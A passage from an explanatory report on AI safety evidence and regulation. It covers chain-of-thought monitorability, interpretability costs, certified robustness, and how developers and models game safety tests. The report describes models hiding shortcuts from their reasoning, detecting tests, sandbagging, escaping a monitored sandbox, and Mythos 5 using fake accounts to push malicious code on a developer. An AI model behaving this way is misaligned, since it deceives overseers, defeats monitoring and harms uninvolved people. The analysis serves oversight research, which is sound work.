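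*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AISI, warns that risks now emerge while companies are still developing their models. AISI plans to work with these companies on voluntary good practice that could later inform formal standards, but says it isn't trying to impose requirements.

### Can a provider rely on similarity to an earlier model?

The EU code lets a provider rely partly on an earlier model, somewhat as a US device maker relies on a predicate. A provider can compare a new model with a safe reference model and treat it as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if the provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant tests of dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences, and have no other known features that would increase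 the risk. The provider can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires.

The EU's comparison is stricter than the FDA's in one respect, because a reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment. A provider therefore can't build a long chain of models that each had only a comparison. But models that were on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can also qualify if there is no good reason to think their risks are unacceptable. The FDA similarly accepts devices sold before 1976, although the AI models are much newer and their providers must know enough about them to make the comparison.

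This gives companies a reason to release modest updates that don't increase dangerous capabilities, which may be what a regulator wants. It also gives them a reason to choose tests that don't detect an increase. The code allows quick, inexpensive tests for this comparison, and a model could match its predecessor on all of them while gaining a dangerous ability they don't measure.

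## How much capability does an AI system give up to be checkable?

How much capability a system gives up depends heavily on what people want to check. Keeping a model's written reasoning easy to monitor takes extra computation and may reduce performance a little. Building a language model whose internal workings people can read has so far taken 100 to 1,000 times more computation than building an ordinary one of similar ability. Getting proofs about image classifiers means accepting lower accuracy. Proofs about general-purpose models face a more basic obstacle, because nobody knows how to write down most of what they would have to show.

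### The price of readable reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose a model has to repair a faulty program and notices that the only test expects the answer 42. If it writes that it will make the program always return 42, the monitor can easily catch the cheating. A monitor that saw only a long list of edits might miss it.

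OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, of how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored. In some, researchers add something to the model's situation, such as a hint about the answer, and the monitor must tell whether it influenced the model. In others, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor must identify which one the model followed. In the rest, the monitor must predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated. In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final answers. They did badly on a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

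The score multiplies the share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

OpenAI studied this trade-off by training a family of models with amounts of pretraining computation that varied about a hundredfold. It gave them all the same further training in maths, science and coding, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more calculation for each word it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down.

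OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up by making this switch. The small model uses more computation in total because it writes so much more. The large model would have scored slightly higher if the developer had used that computation to let it reason for longer.

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters answers a question in 1,000 tokens, while one with 20 billion needs 10,000 (these figures are invented). Computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the small model needs twice as much computation. The user also waits longer unless the small model generates tokens at least ten times as fast. OpenAI's comparison doesn't include waiting time.

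OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small but gives no single figure for it. It trained each size of model only once, and one of the models fell well off the trend. It also measured capability on maths, science and coding questions similar to those in training, so the loss might be greater on unfamiliar work. A developer can switch to a smaller model only if the large model would otherwise have run at low effort, because no smaller model can replace it on a task that needs its full capability. The cost of running the monitors is in addition to the lost capability.

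### Can developers get monitorability for nothing?

Some training makes models easier to monitor as a side effect. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines this effect in models trained on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. The gain requires nothing extra from the developer, but it depends heavily on the training data, and a model can get better at solving problems without becoming easier to monitor. The scores come mainly from a single monitor model and exclude tests where the researchers' interventions rarely changed the model's output.

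Asking the model follow-up questions is another option that gives up little. OpenAI asked models whether they had relied on a hint or done something "sketchy", and gave the monitor the reasoning the models wrote before replying. This made the models easier to monitor, especially those that had reasoned only briefly at first. The replies alone helped less, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user. A developer can save such questions for suspicious cases.

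Measurement errors can create the appearance of a gain with no tradeoff, or of a serious loss, when neither exists. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected such an error in OpenAI's own results. The original tests ran a model 30 times with a hint and 30 times without it. If the hint has no real effect, chance alone will make it look effective about half the time, and the monitor then gets a bad score for failing to find evidence of an effect that doesn't exist.

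This had produced an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run, on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). In fact, the model had almost stopped sandbagging. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and score the monitor on the rest. If fewer than 10% of the problems show a real effect, they report no score. This is statistically sensible, but it would complicate an evidence requirement, because a very well-behaved model might not misbehave often enough to measure how easy it is to monitor.

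Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a simpler measure in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly. But if a model copied an answer from a hint and then wrote a clear, complete justification that never mentioned the hint, that justification might score well on this measure and badly on OpenAI's. Emmons and colleagues recommend using their measure alongside tests against deliberately evasive models.

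The amount of capability a system gives up to be checkable may also rise. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models solve problems without writing anything down, and how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could improve the second. A model with both abilities needs to write less and can choose what to leave out, though neither ability shows that it is hiding anything. Pachocki and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

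### Models that people can read from the inside

A model's written reasoning could leave out something important, so some researchers want to read its internal calculations directly. In an ordinary, "dense" language model, almost all the weights are in use and each neuron has very many connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained models at OpenAI while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

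The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without hurting its performance. The remaining "circuit" was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 parts and nine connections. One part detects the opening mark, another records its type, and a later part copies that type to the end of the text.

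Reading a circuit can reveal a fault before anyone sees it happen. One model kept track of nested lists by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list, which ordinary tests might never have included, would dilute the signal and make the model close its brackets wrongly. It did, and the same method also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

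The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computation, both to train and to run, than dense models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas large language models commonly have hundreds of billions. Better software could reduce the computation needed, but they doubt that models built this way will ever be as efficient as dense ones or match the capability of frontier models.

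According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial share of the surviving weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still describes sparse training as substantially more expensive than ordinary training and hard to extend past tens of millions of nonzero weights. It also notes that larger sparse models can have smaller circuits at the same level of performance. A developer with enough money can therefore make a model more readable without losing capability, at least at this small scale.

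Developers could avoid losing capability by leaving the dense model unchanged and training a sparse one to imitate it, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. They suggest building bridged models only for important behaviour such as deception, for use in safety cases. The safety argument would then depend on how faithfully the sparse model copied the dense one.

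### What does a guarantee cost an image classifier?

A tiny change to a picture shouldn't change an image classifier's answer. People can state this property exactly, which makes image classifiers a good subject for proofs. Ordinary classifiers often lack it, and an attacker can make them mislabel a picture with a change too small for a person to notice. A certified classifier comes with a guarantee that no change below a certain size to a given picture will alter the answer.

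Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed one way to provide this in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The computer makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins easily, a small change to the original can't overturn it. The guarantee covers changes up to size

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ at 0.5, a share of 84% gives a guarantee of about 0.5, and 99% gives about 1.2. The computer can only estimate p from a sample, so in practice the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of complete certainty.

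A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, shifts each colour value by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. The guarantee doesn't cover a larger change, such as a sticker on a road sign, even if it wouldn't confuse a person.

Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer at that size for 49% of pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. Their classifier normally gets almost 89% of pictures right, but only about 83% after noise is added and removed. The builder therefore gives up about six percentage points of ordinary accuracy, and can guarantee a correct answer for only some of the pictures the system still gets right.

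Certification also makes a system slower. Cohen and colleagues certified each picture by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of it, which would be far too slow for a car's camera.

### Proving what a system will do

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part design for guarantees about how an AI system affects the world. A world model describes mathematically the consequences of the system's actions. A specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

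For an infusion pump that adjusts each dose to the patient's breathing, the world model might describe how morphine builds up in the blood and slows breathing. The specification might set a maximum concentration. An AI system could then design the program that controls the doses, and the manufacturer would use that program only if the verifier proved that it couldn't exceed the limit for any patient in the model. Nobody would have to understand or trust the AI that designed it. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach.

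The main objection is that the specification may be wrong. A pump that never delivers medicine satisfies a rule against overdoses. Engineers would have to add that the pump must relieve pain, then decide how much pain is acceptable and how the pump would measure it. This is a practical problem even for narrow systems such as ACAS Xu, whose collision-avoidance tables don't satisfy all the properties researchers proposed for them.

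The world model can also be wrong. If it leaves out patients whose kidneys clear morphine slowly, the proof will still be valid, but some of those patients may be in danger. Supporters can reply that a written model at least lets doctors see who is missing, whereas a test result might not. That is a good argument for pumps and perhaps for electricity grids, where engineers already have good mathematical models, but it is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant. Specifying that an assistant must never help someone build a weapon would require a precise definition of "help" and a model of what every possible reader might do with an answer.

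The proposal is a design and doesn't include a measurement of capability loss. The nearest measured example is probably the ACAS Xu decision diagram, which lost the ability to handle several aircraft at once.

### Will AI-written proofs make checkable systems cheaper?

Proofs about software have traditionally taken a lot of labour. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof that the core of an operating system matched its specification. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took around 20 person-years. The program ran about as fast as similar ones without proofs.

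AI models can now do much of this labour. They write proofs in a language that a small program, such as the core of the Lean proof assistant, can check step by step. The checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, so nobody has to trust the model. If AI cut the labour tenfold, a proof like the one for seL4 would take two person-years. In the earlier payoff calculation, this would lower the cost of passing with honest evidence, so builders could verify components that they previously only tested.

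Easier proofs help mostly with conventional software, including the guards that can supervise an AI system, the sandboxes that contain it and any programs it writes. They therefore favour designs in which a powerful but unverified model produces something simpler that people can check, as in the pump example. They help less with the model itself. A neural network is a precise mathematical object, and researchers can prove simple facts about small ones, but its developers have no specification for most of what they want it to do.

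Proofs also rest on assumptions about everything outside the program. Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and that the compiler correctly turned their code into machine instructions. A proof about the pump's dose limit doesn't cover a nurse who loads the wrong drug. And if an AI model writes the specification as well as the proof, somebody still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they wanted. That work becomes a larger share of the total as proofs become easier to produce.

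### Which architectures would a shared monitorability check favour?

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared limits, with monitorability as the first check. It follows a suggestion made eight days earlier by OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) recommended measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure about the next token as someone guessing a coin toss. Developers would agree not to go below a certain level until they could monitor models well enough. One possible milestone for monitoring is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

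It is hard to compare companies by perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so each token is easier to predict. Suppose two equally good models both have a prediction error (the logarithm of perplexity) of 2.4 per word. If one uses 1.2 tokens per word and the other 1.6, their errors per token are 2.0 and 1.5, and the second looks closer to the limit. Measuring the error per character would solve this.

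Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures in response and is keen to collaborate on shared measures, but sees drawbacks in using perplexity to set a limit. Perplexity doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, so two models with the same score could end up with different abilities.

The proposal's two measures also conflict. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing down their reasoning. If so, a developer who improves a model in the usual way, by lowering its perplexity, both moves it towards the limit and makes the monitoring test harder to pass.

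A check based on written reasoning would favour smaller models that reason at length over designs that do more of their thinking internally, such as those with "recurrent depth". An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers of calculation once, whereas a model with recurrent depth repeats some of those layers before writing anything, so part of its reasoning never appears in words. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that OpenAI used this method in part of its Astra model, and that it can make models considerably cheaper to run. A developer who avoids it to keep the reasoning readable would give up that saving.

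OpenAI said it had limited the use of recurrent depth to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Several experts Kahn quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July.

Astra does seem harder to monitor than earlier models. According to its system card, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, its reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than theirs. Recurrent depth may have contributed, but better pretraining could have had the same effect. Pachocki said in September that he expected monitoring to get harder even without changes in architecture. A ban on recurrent depth might therefore sacrifice its efficiency without keeping models monitorable.

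A check that accepted more kinds of evidence would allow more designs. OpenAI's definition of monitorability lets a monitor use a model's actions and internal activity as well as its written reasoning. If developers could pass the check with evidence from internal activity, a model with recurrent depth might qualify, and research on bridges and other ways to read models would become more valuable. But these methods would first have to work on frontier models.

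If keeping reasoning readable makes a system less capable, and rivals can avoid that loss, OpenAI has a good case for shared rules. But according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has left the first limit open and hasn't said who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A developer choosing an architecture now can't tell whether a model like Astra would comply.

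## Are AI developers and their models gaming safety evidence?

AI safety tests are becoming less informative, but there is little public evidence that anyone is deliberately cheating on them. A test result can lose its meaning in three ways. Developers can try many versions of a model, or many ways of scoring it, and report a favourable result. Training can reward a model for looking safe. A model can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. All three can happen without anyone intending to deceive, and the best-documented training cases were accidents. Companies have also deliberately rewritten some of their own safety rules, but they did so publicly.

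### Publishing the best of ten scores

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put the same question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an undisclosed policy that let a small group of companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period the paper covers.

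In the researchers' simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. By the usual formula for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival. The researchers also entered variants on the real site and found that private testing could improve a company's ranking even if its models were identical or nearly so. When the models are that similar, the gain comes mostly from luck, as in the statistical form of Goodhart's law.

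A developer can produce misleading safety evidence without being dishonest. Making ten candidate models and releasing the one with the best score is ordinary engineering, and that model may really be better than the others. Its score still misleads readers because they don't know about the other nine.

Developers can also tune a model to a test they know. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may have overfitted to the question formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena, in which case they would do worse elsewhere. A tester can make tuning harder by keeping the questions secret, but outsiders then have to trust the tester.

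### Do developers choose their safety results too?

The Chatbot Arena figures concern how much people like a model's answers, not how safe the model is. No comparable study seems to have counted how many versions of a model a company tried before it reported a safety result. But reporting only the best version would inflate a safety score in the same way. Suppose ten versions of a model each comply with 5% of dangerous requests, and the developer tests each version on 200 of them. The luckiest version will on average appear to comply with just under 3%, although it is no safer than the others.

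Developers probably have less reason to maximize safety scores than capability scores, because customers notice a higher ranking more than a wider safety margin. They are most tempted to try again when a model has just missed a pass mark.

There is better evidence that developers have a lot of freedom in how they score a test. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. When the model refused one during a test of its abilities, the testers couldn't tell whether it would have succeeded, and they counted the refusal as a success.

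Suppose a model completes 20 dangerous tasks out of 100, fails 30 and refuses 50. OpenAI's rule counts refusals as successes, which gives 70%. Leaving out the refusals gives 40%, and counting them as failures gives 20%. OpenAI's choice was the cautious one, since it risks overstating the danger. But a developer that wanted to argue that its model was incapable could report 20% from the same results without making a false statement. Martino Lena complains that companies can present such choices as technical details, and that the EU's code of practice doesn't require companies to identify them as choices.

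Developers' wording also affects how much readers learn from safety evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be above two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording is accurate for that figure, but "about two" would have been more informative.

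METR later had much greater access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check either judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

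This looks more like favourable presentation than gaming. Anthropic gave the less flattering version to an outside evaluator and let that evaluator publish its disagreement, whereas Boeing withheld information about MCAS from the people who needed it. The public still has to accept a verdict without seeing most of the evidence for it.

### When training penalises the evidence

If training penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model may keep taking them but stop mentioning them.

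*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a large improvement in safety.

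Bloomfield and Rushby's measure shows how much the evidence weakened. The claim is that the model took no shortcut, and the evidence is that its reasoning doesn't mention one. If the model never mentions a shortcut when it works honestly, this evidence scored about 0.80 before the penalty and 0.47 after it, so it still supported the claim, but much less than before.

Google didn't intend this, and it could happen without the model planning to hide anything, because training strengthens any behaviour that avoids the penalty. Leaving a shortcut out of the reasoning avoided the penalty just as well as not taking the shortcut, and may have been easier to learn. Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

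OpenAI had disclosed a similar accident on 7 May 2026. It had graded the written reasoning of several models while training them, and had since released those models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and some Instant and mini models, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read these models, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough of this grading would make reasoning less reliable, so it tries to avoid the practice.

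Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside review, found OpenAI's investigation mostly convincing. The reviewer estimates that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused, though this figure is a personal judgement.

Google measured a large effect from grading a model's reasoning, while OpenAI found none. Google's penalty may have done more harm because it targeted the behaviour a monitor would look for, but the two companies also used different models and tests. The safest conclusion is that such grading can ruin the reasoning as evidence but doesn't always do so.

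Anthropic has reported the same type of mistake. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz writes that one disclosure in the company's August report was that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Three leading developers have therefore damaged, or risked damaging, a source of evidence they all depend on. They also found and published the errors, which a company trying to game the evidence would be unlikely to do.

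If a regulator refused to approve models whose reasoning mentioned cheating, developers would have a commercial reason to apply the same penalty that Google applied by mistake. The regulator would then see fewer mentions of cheating, whether or not the models cheated less.

### How often do models recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that recognizes a test might give the answers evaluators expect instead of behaving as it would with ordinary users. The most detailed figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

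Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in many simulated situations and used interpretability tools to examine the model's internals. An AI judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level. The figures for three earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

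AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a much higher figure. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's result, because the two used different tests and counted different things. AISI counted every case in which the model considered the possibility, while Anthropic counted only those in which awareness seemed to affect the model's behavior.

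AISI's figure also can't show how well the model tells tests apart from real work. A model that raises the possibility of a test in nearly every case might raise it in real work too. To find out, researchers would need to know how often it suspects a test with real users.

### What does recognising a test prove?

A good test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell when it is being tested, because this gives an unsafe model another way to pass. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 20% of situations it believes are real, but in only 1% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects 96% of the tests, it will misbehave in under 2% of the tests overall. Now suppose a safe model misbehaves in 1% of situations, whether or not they are tests. In 100 tests, evaluators would expect about two failures from the unsafe model and one from the safe model, so they couldn't reliably tell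 the two apart.

The safe model in this example might recognise just as many tests, so the 96% figure doesn't show which kind of model Mythos 5.2 is. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude may point out a suspected test but should behave as though the consequences could be real. A model that followed this guidance perfectly would still score highly for awareness.

The 43% figure comes closer to showing an effect, because it counts only cases where the suspicion is linked to a choice. But that choice could be to behave better, to behave worse or to mention the suspicion. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers don't know how much to discount the test results.

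Researchers can look for the effect by changing the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the situation the same. Anthropic tried this with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. In about 29% of the main behavioural tests, the model's internal activity showed signs that it recognised the test, but its written reasoning didn't mention it. When researchers suppressed that activity, the model behaved somewhat worse. This suggests the ordinary tests made the model look slightly better than it was, though suppressing the activity could also have affected its behaviour in other ways.

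Believing that it is being tested can make a model behave worse as well as better. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations, in which the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated.

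Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in simulations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This makes it hard for a developer to excuse the attack on the grounds that the model thought nobody real would be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model calls the situation a simulation in its reasoning.

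When a model suspects it is being tested, a pass becomes less informative, though a failure still is. This is awkward for developers, who mostly need passes. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when evaluators repeated the investigation, and XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of the test. Either would produce the same good behaviour in the test, so repeating it won't settle the disagreement.

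凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports AISI's finding that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are monitored. In a separate experiment, AISI instructed models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 actually made succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

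AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes the runs in which the model refused to take part, which made up 64% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The experiment measures what a model can do when told to try, not how often it would try by itself. The result still means that the absence of an alert is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was with earlier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AISI's results, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

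Developers know about the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of biological, chemical and nuclear risks. Underperformance is particularly serious in that assessment because it would make an inability argument look stronger.

### Can a company rewrite the rule it might fail?

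Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company expects to take as its models become more capable. In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version that dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the change among actions that he thought cast doubt on the company's commitment to safety. He also objected to a separate compliance framework that has no binding rules for models used inside the company.

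*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Dario Amodei's reply, in which he defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. He argues more broadly that Anthropic can raise industry standards by showing that responsible development is possible, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He thinks a company that stopped alone would lose that influence. He also lists decisions that cost Anthropic money, such as strong safeguards against biological misuse.

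Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. If so, the decisions are weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if only a safety rule stood in the way of a profitable model. A commitment to stop matters most in that situation, when a company will also find flexibility most attractive.

The revision resembles avoidance, because a lighter requirement now applies. But Anthropic changed the rule, not the description of its product. In the earlier payoff calculation, the option to revise a voluntary rule limits how much the rule can influence design, because a company can save money by revising it once honest evidence would cost more than the resulting criticism.

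Even so, the revision may make employees more willing to report bad news. If failing to show that a model is safe means halting the business, they are under great pressure to find that it is safe, and the revision removes that automatic penalty. Anthropic did report bad news in August, when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This change doesn't prove that the new policy made the company more candid, because the models had also become more capable since February.

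Smaller changes can matter too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. There may have been good scientific reasons for both updates, but moving a threshold in either direction while models are close to it makes it harder for outsiders to compare successive reports.

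OpenAI made a related choice with Astra. According to Martino Lena, it released the model despite the loss of monitorability, relied on the model's alignment as the main safeguard, and said it wouldn't accept any further loss. Because that limit was set at the level Astra had already reached, it couldn't affect Astra's design, but it could affect the next model's if OpenAI keeps to it.

### A low rating that depends on limited ability

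METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

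They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, a low risk rating is weak evidence if the same methods might have produced it for a more dangerous model. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

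The Next Web reports that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models helping with biological weapons didn't run on conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Even good test results for a filter provide no assurance about conversations it doesn't check.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and their conclusions stayed the same.

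*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued the month before that METR couldn't hold the company to account, because it has too few staff, it has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it, and some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR acknowledges those ties. They are a good reason not to treat METR as a regulator, but in its October review METR read Anthropic's reports and published its objections, whereas QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading BAE Systems' reports.

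METR's reason for agreeing is in effect an inability argument, so it will weaken as models improve. It also depends on tests accurately measuring what the models can do. Anthropic lists among its limitations that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that capabilities could change suddenly as models grow. The October verdict applies only to the models Anthropic had by mid-July. Mythos 5.2 came out less than four months later, and by Anthropic's measure, awareness of being tested affects its choices more often than it affected its predecessors' choices.

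## Which evidence requirements are hard to game and leave room for better designs?

The requirements that best resist gaming while leaving room for better designs specify what must be shown about a product, let developers choose how to build it, and have outsiders check it in conditions close to ordinary use. Europe's road tests for car emissions come fairly close to this. They work because regulators can define acceptable emissions exactly and measure them cheaply. AI regulators can't yet do either for most of the risks they worry about, so more depends on who judges the evidence and how easily the tests can be changed.

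### Why did Britain move away from prescribed methods?

Prescriptive regulation requires a company to take specific measures, such as fitting a particular kind of firewall, while goal-based regulation sets an outcome and requires the company to show that it has achieved it.

On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and 167 people died. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the next shift started the pump without knowing this. The platform's firewalls couldn't withstand an explosion. The designers had planned the platform for oil, and the owner later added gas equipment close to the control room.

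Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator and that rules set goals where possible. Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha the month before the disaster, and he thought such visits were too superficial to show how well a company managed its risks. A company that only has to follow rules may stop looking for dangers the rules don't mention, such as gas equipment beside a control room. The government accepted his recommendations, and the new regulations took effect in 1993.

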